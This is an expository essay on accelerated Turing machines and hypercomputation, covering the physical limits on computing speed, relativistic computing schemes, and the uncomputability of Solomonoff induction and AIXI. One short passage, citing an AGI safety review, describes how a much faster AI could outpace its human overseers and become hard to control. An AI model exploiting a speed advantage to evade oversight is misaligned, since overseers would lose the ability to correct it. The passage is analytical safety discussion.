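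Copeland and Shagrir find that writers use the term "accelerating Turing machine" for two kinds of machine. Some definitions include a final stage, at which the machine has a definite configuration after all its infinitely many steps, and others do not. Following Benacerraf, they call the work of a machine with a final stage a "super-duper task", since it consists of infinitely many operations and then one more. They argue that such a machine is not a Turing machine.

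A machine without a final stage can be a Turing machine, but it cannot compute the halting function internally. Whether it can do so externally depends on what a Turing machine is. Purists hold that a Turing machine is a purely abstract object, like a number, so nothing remains to be read after the stages in its definition. Realists hold that it is an imagined machine in space and time, whose parts act on one another, so there may still be a tape with a mark on it after those stages, even though the rule table does not cover that moment.

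| What people call an accelerated Turing machine | Is it a Turing machine? | Does it compute the halting function? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine with a final stage, such as Hamkins's | No | Yes, given a suitable rule for that stage |
| A machine without a final stage, on the purist view | Yes | No |
| A machine without a final stage, on the realist view | Yes | Externally, but not internally |

Copeland and Shagrir argue that Turing himself was not a purist. Dresner and Rechter (2016), in *From Symbol to 'Symbol', to Abstract Symbol*, concede that Turing presented his machines in realist terms, but they think his treatment of symbols prepared the way for purism. They also argue that we need the abstract conception to analyse what Turing machines can compute, and to debate what it takes for a physical object to realise one. This dispute affects how we should read a statement such as "an accelerated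 Turing machine solves the halting problem", which can be true or false depending on how its terms are defined, but it doesn't change what a given device would display.

### Müller's objection

The objection in Müller (2011), *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, concerns what a device could do, so changing the definitions would not remove it. Müller calls the break between the infinite series of steps and the moment after it the "Benacerraf gap". If nothing connects the two, the symbol on the square at one second is not a result of the computation, and the machine has no output.

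Inferring what the square holds at the end requires a principle such as "the square changes if and only if the program changes it". Suppose the program writes the digits of π one after another on that square. By this principle, the square ends up holding one of those digits. But π has no last digit, so the program replaced every digit it wrote, and none can still be there. Müller concludes that an accelerated machine either has no output or involves a contradiction.

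The halting procedure changes its square at most once, so it does not lead to this contradiction. Müller anticipates the reply and asks what general principle would permit such well-behaved programs while ruling out the π program. He considers three, and finds that each rules out too much:

- *Nothing can be the effect of infinitely many causes.* This excludes the π program, but also the halting procedure's 0. The 0 counts as an answer only if it results from all the infinitely many steps, none of which found a halt.
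- *Nothing can have infinitely many effects.* This excludes every accelerated machine, because starting one has infinitely many effects.
- *Anything that changes infinitely often then goes out of existence without any effect.* The accelerated machine itself changes infinitely often, so the symbol on the square could not be its effect.

However, Copeland's example of the two voltages suggests that no such principle is necessary. A square can change infinitely often or always keep its last symbol, but it can't do both. The π program could still run on the machine and its square would end up in some condition, but the principle that a square always keeps its last symbol could not then be true.

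Philosophers disagree in a similar way about Benardete paradoxes. In one, infinitely many gods intend to block a walker's path, each a little nearer to the start than the god before. Some philosophers respond with causal finitism, the view that nothing can have infinitely many causes, which is one of the principles Müller considers. Schmid and Malpass, in *Benardete Paradoxes, Causal Finitism, and the Unsatisfiable Pair Diagnosis*, defend the simpler response that the situations are logically impossible, so no further principle is needed to rule them out. Causal finitists object that some "mysterious force" would then have to prevent the situations from arising. This objection does not apply to the accelerated machine, because nothing has to prevent the π program from running.

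A version of Müller's difficulty does arise inside the halting procedure, which adds one to a counter on every pass. If the machine keeps the counter in binary on the same squares, the last digit alternates between 0 and 1 forever, like Thomson's lamp. That digit's square has no last symbol, so requiring every square on the tape to keep its last symbol would be inconsistent, even though the output square may settle.

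A programmer could avoid this by making the machine copy each new value of the counter, and each new stage of the simulation, onto fresh tape. Every square would then change only finitely many times, so each could keep its last symbol. The head would have no final position and the machine would have no final state, but reading the answer requires neither.

The halting procedure therefore has at least one consistent description. Fernández Cuesta (2023), in *¿Existen las máquinas aceleradas de Turing?*, separates logical from physical possibility and similarly concludes that accelerated Turing machines are logically possible and exist as abstract objects. Müller himself sees little hope of proving that machines of this general kind are contradictory in every possible world. He objects to mechanisms in which each state causes the next. We can stipulate in a mathematical definition that the output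 square keeps its symbol, but in a physical machine the materials would have to make this happen, even while the parts around the square worked faster than any fixed limit.

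## Whether any physical process could run such a machine

The most direct way to build an accelerated Turing machine would be to make each step of a real device last half as long as the one before. If the first step lasted half a second, step 144 would last about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which is less than the Planck time of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Physicists obtain the Planck time by combining the speed of light with the constants that govern gravity and quantum mechanics, and most of them consider it meaningless to talk about anything shorter. Aaronson (2005) points out in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that the machine would reach the Planck time in fewer than 150 steps. He was surprised that most of the papers he read on such machines did not discuss quantum effects.

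After 143 steps, the machine would have followed the tested program for at most 16 steps, because the halting procedure described earlier restarts its simulation on every pass. Even if the whole run lasted 13.8 billion years, the age of the universe, step 203 would be shorter than the Planck time. If each step were only 1% shorter than the last, a one-second run would get through about 9,500 steps before they became shorter than the Planck time. No other schedule avoids the problem, because infinitely many steps that each lasted at least a Planck time would take forever.

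### The energy of a very short step

Quantum mechanics requires more energy for shorter steps. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least h/(4E) to change into a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the original. Here h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A step that lasts t seconds therefore needs an energy of at least h/(4t), so halving the step's duration doubles the minimum energy.

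The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies, and each part goes through a cycle at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at time t and the original state has a real and an imaginary component. The real component is a weighted average of the cosines of the angles 2πEₙt/h, where Eₙ is the energy of part n. Apart from its sign, the imaginary component is the same average of the sines. For any angle x that is not negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Averaging over the parts gives

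real component ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) × imaginary component

Two states are fully distinguishable only when both components are zero. At that moment 4Et/h must be at least 1, which is the bound.

The table applies this bound to the accelerated machine.

| Step | Duration (seconds) | Minimum energy (joules) | Distance light travels during the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.3 × 10⁻³⁴ | 150,000 km |
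| 30 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 28 cm |
| 62 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ m, less than the width of an atom |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻²² m |
| 144 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁵ m |

Step 144 needs slightly less energy than a tonne of TNT releases, but that energy is difficult to fit into the space available. Nothing travels faster than light, so the part of the machine that carries out a step can be no wider than the distance light covers during that step. Each new step doubles the energy and halves the width of the space for it. Energy collapses into a black hole if it all lies within a certain radius, which grows in proportion to the energy. A rough calculation shows that this happens once a step is shorter than about 2.5 Planck times, and step 143 is the first that short.

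Svozil remarks that no accepted physical principle stops the energy from growing geometrically in this way, at least up to the Planck scale. Even if he is right, the machine completes only about 140 steps.

However, energy alone does not determine how fast a computer can run. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum system that carries out any chosen number of operations while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. Its state spreads across many stages of the calculation at once, so each operation changes it only slightly. The ratio of speed to energy grows without limit as the number of operations increases. Jordan concludes that a speed limit also requires limits on how densely a system can hold information and how fast signals can travel. The black-hole calculation includes the speed of light, but it assumes that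 each step ends in a state fully distinct from the last, which is not the case in Jordan's design. His design needs one extra quantum bit for every operation, so a limit on memory would limit the number of operations it could perform.

Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, built a more general argument on two similar limits. Nayebi (2012) explains in *Practical Intractability* that Gandy assumed the smallest parts of a machine have some minimum size and that no effect travels faster than light. He turned these assumptions into four principles for machines that work in separate steps, and proved that any machine obeying them computes only what a Turing machine can. Newtonian physics imposes neither limit, and the mathematician Brian Davies used this freedom to design a machine that relies only on physics known in 1850. It builds a smaller, faster copy of itself, which then does the same. Davies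 accepts that the quantum nature of matter makes his machine impossible.

### Heat, errors and memory

Erasing information also takes energy. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Under the laws of physics, two different states never merge into one, so the information in an erased bit ends up in the random motion of molecules.

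Landauer's principle sets no limit on speed, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid the energy loss by using only reversible operations. But real computers make errors, and Reilly and Lloyd (2025) point out in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that correcting errors means erasing them, so at any fixed error rate, however small, the energy needed grows in proportion to the number of steps. Infinitely many steps would then take infinite energy, whether the machine performed them in one second or over infinite time.

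An accelerated machine also needs infinite memory to decide anything an ordinary Turing machine cannot. Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on memory by imagining an object being slowly lowered into a black hole. If the second law of thermodynamics is not to be violated, an object of energy E and radius R can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A one-litre sphere that weighs a kilogram can therefore hold at most about 10⁴² bits. Adding energy raises the limit only until the region becomes a black hole, so, according to Aaronson, no region can hold more than about 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of its surface.

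In one second, a signal from the machine's head can travel 300,000 kilometres, so all the tape the machine could use lies within that distance. A sphere of that radius can hold at most about 10⁸⁷ bits. By Calude and Staiger's theorem, the machine therefore could not decide anything that an ordinary Turing machine cannot, even if its steps could keep getting shorter forever.

### The most that one kilogram can compute

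Bremermann (1962) conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass, including the mass of its power supply. He derived this limit by converting the mass m into energy, mc², and dividing by Planck's constant, h, to get the highest frequency at which the system could send signals. For one gram, that frequency is 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ cycles per second, which at one bit per cycle is close to his figure.

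Bremermann calculated in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* that, under this rule, a computer the size of the Earth could not have processed more than about 10⁹³ bits since the Earth formed. Checking every combination of 309 yes-or-no choices would reach that limit. He concluded that speed alone would not overcome the difficulties in pattern recognition and theorem proving, where the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Computers have since become very good at both, but this took better methods as well as faster machines.

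Other physicists objected that Bremermann had misread the relation between energy and time. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) instead applied Margolus and Levitin's bound to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If all its mass became usable energy, the computer could perform 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd likens to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, it would have to give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts to get rid of the errors, about as much as the Sun.

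This total doesn't depend on how the computer divides its work, because spreading the energy over more processors makes each of them slower. But most of the speed comes from working in parallel, because a signal takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, roughly ten billion times as long as a bit takes to flip. If every step needed a result from the far side, this computer could take only about three billion steps per second, roughly the clock rate of an ordinary laptop.

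Squeezing the computer makes it more serial. At the extreme it becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, and a signal can travel around it in about the time a bit takes to flip, some 10⁻³⁴ seconds. Lloyd estimates that it would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and perform at most about 10³² operations. Reilly and Lloyd doubt that anyone could program it, since it would probably make more errors than it could get rid of, and decoding the answer from its radiation might be extremely hard.

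Today's computers are far below these limits. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, some 20,000 times the thermal energy kT at room temperature. They also estimate that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 10²¹ operations per second. Lloyd's kilogram could perform 5 × 10²⁹ times as many. The gap exists partly because almost all the energy of an ordinary computer is locked up in the mass of its particles, and partly because the computer uses huge numbers of electrons to store each bit, which makes it reliable and easier to manufacture.

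A less extreme computer would keep its matter intact and store one bit on each atomic nucleus. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram version could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If the world's total computing power grew this fast, it would match this computer after about 32 years and the exploding one after about 49. The ultimate limits are therefore too remote to affect a forecast for the next decade, which depends far more on the supply of chips and electricity.

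### Running forever on another path through spacetime

In *Is Feasibility in Physics Limited by Fantasy Alone?*, Calude and Svozil are more hopeful. They point out that physicists can now turn mercury into gold, though anyone who promised this a century ago would have seemed a quack. They offer no way around the Planck scale, but they suggest that relativity might instead allow a computer to run forever at an ordinary speed while somebody else sees the result in a finite time.

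Relativity makes this conceivable because two clocks that separate and meet again can record different amounts of time. The time a clock records along its own path is its proper time. The simplest scheme is to leave a computer running on Earth, fly away at nearly the speed of light, and return when the computer has finished. At 99% of the speed of light, the computer runs for about seven seconds for each second that passes on the spacecraft.

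Aaronson objects that for the gain to grow exponentially with the length of the trip, the energy must grow exponentially too. The fuel tank then becomes so large that fuel at the far end takes exponentially long to affect the traveller. Waiting close to a black hole has a similar drawback, because escaping takes exponentially more energy the closer the traveller goes. Both schemes give only a finite gain in any case.

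An infinite gain requires a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after David Malament and Mark Hogarth. It contains a path of infinite proper time that lies entirely in the past of a single point, which an observer can reach in a finite proper time. The computer follows the endless path while it simulates a program, and it sends a signal if the program halts. As with Copeland's hooter, if no signal has arrived by the time the observer reaches the point, the program runs forever. None of the computer's steps has to be short, so the Planck time is not an obstacle.

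General relativity allows such spacetimes, including some models of rotating black holes. But *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) points out that the computer would have to keep working forever by its own clock and would still need an infinite tape. Nayebi agrees with the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini that people are unlikely ever to build such a machine or make it reliable.

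Hogarth anticipated the complaint that our universe may not be like this. In a dialogue he wrote, one character replies that an ordinary Turing machine may not fit into our universe either, since a cosmic collapse could cut off its calculation. Aaronson thinks the comparison fails because theorems about Turing machines generally have finite versions that apply to real computers. For example, Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer found a problem in logic whose instances of size 610 require a circuit of at least 10¹²⁵ gates. Aaronson doubts that we can learn anything comparable about the physical world from claims about machines that run for infinitely many steps.

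### Borsten and Kim's limit on time advantage

*Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) examines whether quantum effects prevent these schemes from working. It defines the time advantage, α, as the computer's proper time divided by the observer's. If α is 1,000, the computer runs for 1,000 years while one year passes for the observer.

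They begin with flat spacetime, without gravity. In the twin paradox, the twin who accelerates ages less, so the observer should accelerate while the computer coasts. Their calculation uses units in which c, ħ and Boltzmann's constant all equal 1, and the function sinh x, which is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. The related function cosh x is (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2.

1. The observer accelerates at a steady rate a for a proper time τ. In the frame where the observer started at rest, this takes a time of sinh(aτ)/a and covers a distance of (cosh(aτ) − 1)/a.
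2. A coasting clock that travels between the same two events records the square root of the time squared minus the distance squared. For the computer, this simplifies to (2/a) sinh(aτ/2).
3. Dividing by τ gives α = sinh(aτ/2)/(aτ/2).
4. According to quantum field theory, an accelerating observer finds empty space warm, with a temperature of a/2π. This is the Unruh effect. An observer who can survive temperatures up to T can therefore accelerate at no more than 2πT, so α is at most sinh(πTτ)/(πTτ).
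5. For positive x, sinh x divided by x is less than eˣ. Therefore ln α ≤ πTτ.

If an observer accelerates at the strength of Earth's gravity for a year, the computer gets only about 4% more time than the observer. After ten years, it has had about 17 times as much. This can keep growing exponentially, so the bound doesn't limit the advantage for an observer with unlimited time. It does rule out an infinite advantage in a finite time, because the observer would have to survive an infinite temperature.

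For engineering purposes, the bound is extremely generous. It would allow an observer who can survive 300 kelvin, about room temperature, to reach an advantage of roughly e to the power of 120 trillion in one second. That would take an acceleration of more than 10²¹ times Earth's gravity, and the fuel problem would stop any real traveller long before then.

Borsten and Kim notice that Bekenstein's limit on memory has the same form. If a computer has energy E, diameter D and N possible memory states, then ln N ≤ πED in the same units. The diameter replaces the observer's time, and the constant π is the same.

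### Schemes that seem to allow a larger advantage

Borsten and Kim then look for other ways to beat the bound. The table shows three schemes that do worse over a long trip.

| Scheme | What limits it | Time advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The observer circles the computer at radius R with acceleration a | Radiation similar to that of the Unruh effect | √(1 + aR), however long the trip lasts |
| The observer accelerates in de Sitter space, an expanding universe with a characteristic radius L | The Unruh effect | Levels off near 2πTL |
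| The observer coasts around a closed universe and returns without accelerating | The Casimir effect, which gives empty space in a closed universe an energy that a fast observer experiences more strongly | Grows only as the square root of the energy the observer can withstand |

Anti-de Sitter space, a model universe with a negative cosmological constant, is a harder case because it is a Malament–Hogarth spacetime. The observer stays in place while the computer accelerates towards the edge of space, so the computer runs for an infinite proper time but the observer waits only a finite time for the result. The computer experiences a constant temperature T. If it can survive collisions with particles of energy up to E, it lasts for roughly e^(E/T), since energetic particles are exponentially rare. In an infinite time, though, it will almost certainly meet a particle that destroys it. The advantage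 α is therefore finite, and ln α is at most about 4E times the observer's proper time.

With a rotating black hole, the observer enters while the computer stays outside and sends signals in. Such a hole has an outer and an inner horizon, and by the time the observer reached the inner one, they would have received signals from the whole infinite future outside. But black holes evaporate, so the hole would not last forever unless something sustained it. Radiation at the hole's own temperature could do this, but it would eventually destroy the computer, as in anti-de Sitter space.

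This makes the advantage finite, but it can still exceed the bound because the observer can make the fall as short as they like. If the observer could get through the inner horizon and repeat the trick, the bound would fail. Borsten and Kim therefore appeal to Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz's no-transmission principle, a proposal about quantum gravity which implies that nobody survives the crossing. The observer could then use the trick only once, and the bound would still hold as a long-term average.

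The argument depends even more on the no-transmission principle for a black hole with the greatest possible spin or charge. Such a hole has a temperature of zero, so heat need not destroy the computer. Its two horizons coincide, and only the principle rules out the observer crossing. The case against an infinite advantage is weaker here than in flat spacetime, where it follows from the Unruh effect, a standard prediction of quantum field theory.

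Borsten and Kim work through particular spacetimes and do not prove a theorem covering every spacetime. They also assume that the observer has a body, which excludes observers who consist purely of information. A machine might scan such an observer's mind and transmit the data as light, for which no proper time passes. The observer's proper time would then be zero and the time advantage infinite. In flat spacetime, however, the computer would complete only finitely many steps before the signal came back, so this observer could not solve the halting problem this way.

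## What unlimited speed would add to a reasoner

If computers could run at any speed despite these obstacles, they could run an existing mind faster, giving it more time to think without changing how it thinks. They could also carry out methods of reasoning that are far too slow for any real computer, such as testing every possible explanation of the evidence. An exhaustive method like this could find answers that the mind would never reach by its usual methods.

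### A mind that runs a thousand times faster

If a computer accurately simulated a human brain at a thousand times its normal speed, the simulated person would live through a century in about 37 days and have almost 17 minutes to think during each second that passed outside. For that person, a ten-second question from someone outside would last nearly three hours, and an eight-hour wait for an email reply would last eleven months.

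*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers a society of such minds in a simulated world. If their surroundings speed up along with them, they notice nothing, unless they can see the outside world, which seems to slow down. Their speed could even increase without limit. If the first year of their lives took a year to simulate, and each later year took half as long as the one before, an endless future would fit into two years of outside time. To the people inside, the outside world would seem to slow to a stop.

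At first, outside observers could record events in the simulated world and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually their equipment would be too slow to record anything except coarse statistics. Even a complete record might look like noise, because fully compressed data is indistinguishable from random data. Hutter concludes that computing speed could explode without anybody observing an explosion of intelligence.

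Hutter's other cases show that the effect depends on what the extra computing power speeds up.

| Use of the extra computing power | Effect |
|---|---|
| Speeding up the minds and their surroundings equally | The minds notice no change |
| Speeding up only the minds | They think longer about each observation, but have fewer observations for each hour of thought |
| Speeding up only the surroundings | The minds have more information for each decision, but less time to think about it |
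| Adding more minds at the same speed | No individual becomes more intelligent, though the society may invent things faster |

Speeding up only the minds eventually leaves them short of information. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what any amount of thought can extract from a limited set of observations.

Memory imposes another limit. If a simulated brain has a fixed amount of memory, follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, it must eventually repeat the same thoughts in the same order forever, just as Calude and Staiger's machines with finite memory end up repeating themselves. A mind with an endless life could keep having new thoughts only if its memory kept growing or it kept receiving new information.

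### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence. Adapting an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, he says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes the point more strongly, saying that a dog will never beat a decent human player, however fast it thinks. Walsh accepts that faster computers have helped AI, partly by letting it learn from more data, but points out that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training.

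The argument is convincing for dogs, but it doesn't extend to every slow or unskilled thinker. With unlimited speed and paper, a person who had just learned the rules of chess and had no talent for it could follow every line of play to its end, as in Shannon's method. This novice would never lose from a position that could be won or drawn. The novice can do this because people can follow a written procedure, which dogs cannot.

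A fast enough reasoner could also search for better methods. The novice might write out every chess program up to a certain length, play them against each other and keep the winner. The same approach works for any problem where the reasoner can write down candidate methods and test them.

Walsh anticipates part of this reply. He says that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it, and that learning algorithms often reach a level that further tuning does not improve. He added in 2016 that deep learning had succeeded at recognising speech and images but had not improved deep learning itself. That is no longer safe to assume, because Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. They also think it plausible that current models already help to produce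 training data for their successors.

Speed helps a reasoner to the extent that its methods can use it. Hutter notes that many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, but that on realistic learning problems most level off before reaching the best possible answer. Genewein and colleagues observe that just adding computing power to a brute-force search fails on almost every problem of realistic size. Progress has come mostly from finding ways to search less.

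A fast enough mind would be hard to supervise even if it never improved. *AGI Safety Literature Review* warns that a large difference in speed would make an AI system very hard for people to control. If overseers took a day to agree on a response, a mind running a thousand times faster than theirs would have the equivalent of almost three years to prepare for it.

### The Chinese room at unlimited speed

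Philosophers have also asked whether speed could affect understanding. In John Searle's Chinese room argument, published in 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. The answers could pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that following a program for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

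In 1998 Copeland objected that this argument covers only programs a person could carry out by hand. Turing's 1938 doctoral thesis had described a more general kind of machine, the oracle machine. It also manipulates symbols according to fixed rules, but one of its basic operations is beyond any Turing machine or any clerk with pen and paper, such as deciding whether any given Turing machine will halt. If the brain were an oracle machine, Searle's clerk could not carry out its program, so the argument would not apply to it.

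Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci replied in 2001 that the clerk could work on the accelerated timetable. In their "Zeus room", the clerk answers a halting question by simulating the program through infinitely many steps. They argued that the clerk would work much faster than in Searle's version but would understand no more Chinese.

Copeland answered that they had left out what happens to the clerk after the infinite run. When his own machine for printing π finishes, its scanner is nowhere in the universe. But the clerk must still exist at the end, because Searle's argument depends on a fact about the clerk, that he or she does not understand Chinese. The program may also ask several halting questions, or infinitely many, and the clerk would have to return to the desk after each one. There is also an endless hierarchy of oracle machines, each able to answer halting questions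 about the machines below it, and the clerk would have to be able to imitate all of them to rescue Searle's general claim.

Copeland's combined device avoids the problem of repeated questions by starting a new accelerated machine for each one. Using a new clerk for each question wouldn't work here, because Searle's argument is about what a single person understands. Bringsjord and his colleagues could stipulate that the clerk returns with memory intact, but they would then have to show that this is consistent with everything the clerk has done. Neither side claims that speed produces understanding. They disagree only about systems more powerful than a Turing machine, so the dispute does not affect Searle's argument about ordinary programs, however fast they run.

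### Predicting by considering every program

Speed matters more when it makes an impractical method usable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, ask how we could solve the problem of AI if we had infinite computing power. Chess and Go would become trivial, but it is less obvious what a computer should calculate to predict the stock market or look after a child. They start from Solomonoff induction, a theory of learning that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

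Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence will continue by considering every program that could have produced it so far, and it gives shorter programs more weight. To see where the weights come from, imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and choose each bit of its program by tossing a coin. A particular program p that is |p| bits long then comes up with probability 2^(−|p|). The probability that the computer's output begins with a string x is

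M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

After x, the predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit it. One is 5 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 8 bits long and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 8/9. If the next symbol is 1, the shorter program no longer fits.

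Solomonoff induction learns fast. Suppose a computable process, which may include chance, generates the data, and a predictor who knew the process would make E errors on average. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem by Hutter that Solomonoff induction makes at most E + O(√E) errors on average, so the number of extra errors grows no faster than the square root of E.

No program can compute these predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a short proof, which resembles the proof of the halting theorem:

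1. Suppose a program could compute the predictions. Use it to write a sequence that always defies them. At each place, write 0 if the predicted probability of a 1 is more than one half, and otherwise write 1.
2. Every symbol in this sequence had a predicted probability of at most one half. For the first t symbols, M is therefore at most 2^(−t).
3. The procedure in step 1 is itself a program that prints the sequence. If it is L bits long, M can never fall below 2^(−L), however many symbols it has printed.
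4. Once t is greater than L, steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

A computer can still approach M(x) from below. It runs all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls, but nobody can tell how far it is below M(x), because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might still print x.

### AIXI, an agent that plans with these predictions

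Hutter extended this method from prediction to action in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. It considers every environment that a program could generate, gives simpler environments more weight, and adjusts the weights as observations arrive. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments with the same weights, although others may do better in particular environments.

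To prove that AIXI is not computable either, Leike and Hutter suppose that a program could compute its choices. An environment could then run that program to predict AIXI's actions. It gives a reward of 0 for as long as AIXI acts as predicted, and a reward of 1 forever after AIXI first does anything else. As AIXI learned from its rewards, the value it expected from acting as predicted would fall close to 0. But this environment had some positive weight w from the beginning, so doing something else would have an expected value of at least w. AIXI would therefore depart from the predicted actions, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices.

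### Which versions an accelerated machine could run

Many uncomputable problems are limit-computable, meaning an ordinary program can reach the right answer by guessing and revising. Leike and Hutter worked out which versions of ideal reasoners such as AIXI are limit-computable. Their results for AIXI depend on two details.

If two actions have exactly the same value, ever closer estimates will never establish that they are equal. This is a problem for an agent that must choose the very best action, but not for one that accepts any action within a small margin of the best.

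The other detail is how the agent values the future. Some programs that AIXI considers eventually stop producing observations, as if the world had ended. Hutter's original definition for an endless future counts rewards only in worlds that go on forever. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action earns a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another earns a tiny reward in a world that continues forever but gives no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent chooses the larger one. The revised definition is also easier to compute.

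| Method | Is it limit-computable? |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictions | Yes |
| The same, leaving out programs that print only finitely many symbols | No, for at least some universal computers |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime, accepting a small margin | Yes |
| AIXI with an endless future, original definition | No, for at least some universal computers, even with a margin |
| AIXI with an endless future, revised definition, accepting a small margin | Yes |

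For versions of AIXI that must find the exact best action, Leike and Hutter prove only that the problem is at most one or two levels above the limit-computable problems in the hierarchy of uncomputable problems. If the environment never ends and the agent already knows its rules, an ordinary computer can find an action within any chosen margin of the best.

An accelerated machine that may change its output square finitely often could therefore display a suitable action for the versions of AIXI marked "yes". The agent would need a new run for every decision, which Copeland's combined device could provide. That device may be unable to compute the exact versions, but Hamkins's infinite-time machines could, since they can decide the truth of every statement of first-order arithmetic.

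Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal that is not limit-computable is useless as a guide to practice, because no ordinary computer can approach it. But even a limit-computable ideal can require far too much computation to be practical. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to consider, and there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits. At 10²¹ operations per second, the earlier estimate for all the world's computers combined, spending one operation on each program would take about 80 years.

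### What the ideal agent would still lack

In the example of the sequence 0101, the probability of 8/9 already takes every relevant program into account. More computing would not change it, but seeing the next symbol would show which prediction was right. Likewise, when two explanations fit all the evidence so far, choosing between them takes new evidence rather than more computing. The weights are also partly a matter of choice, since a program's length depends on the language of the universal computer. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat this choice as unimportant in the long run, but that it may matter in practice, where data is limited.

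An agent can gather evidence it lacks by experimenting, but it must wait for the world to respond. AIXI experiments when it expects the information to increase its later reward, and Genewein and colleagues consider this an automatic solution to the problem of when to explore. But Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI explores too little to remove the bias in its initial weights, so it may never learn to act as well as it could. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a limit-computable agent that also explores for the sake of information. The agent's average performance over time approaches the best possible in every environment of the kind it considers.

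AIXI also needs somebody to give it a goal. It maximises a reward that comes from outside, and its definition does not specify what should earn that reward or how much a reward next year is worth compared with one today. Hutter argues that there is no rationality without a goal, because reasoning that merely produces one true statement after another achieves nothing. Unlimited speed would help an agent pursue its goal equally well whether that goal was good or bad.

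Finally, AIXI has no accurate model of itself. It considers only environments that a program could generate, and no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world or recognise another AIXI there. Building it out of accelerated machines would not help, because an ordinary program could not generate a world that contained such machines. According to Genewein and colleagues, Alexander Meulemans and others extended the theory in 2025 to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other agents like themselves.

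### Infinite machines as upper bounds

In *Infinitely Complex Machines*, Steinhart (2007) argues that infinite machines are worth studying even if none exist, because they set upper bounds on what finite machines can do and help map the range of possible minds. If human brains are finite, we can ask whether every mind must be finite, or whether brains are finite only because of what they are made of. In *Supermachines and Superminds*, Steinhart (2003) imagines minds that perceive every detail of infinitely detailed objects and think in languages with infinitely long expressions.

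Steinhart finds accelerated Turing machines rather dull as minds. They take no input while they run, so a mind made of one would be "solipsistic", with nobody to perceive or act upon. He therefore moves on to infinite machines that exchange signals. They play a version of noughts and crosses on an infinite board, which fits into a finite area because its squares shrink towards the edges.

An unlimited machine's performance is an upper bound on what faster hardware can achieve, and this bound is most informative when it is low. A simple strategy already plays ordinary noughts and crosses perfectly, so an infinitely fast player could do no better. It couldn't predict fair coin tosses either. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still guesses wrong about half the time, and so does Solomonoff induction.

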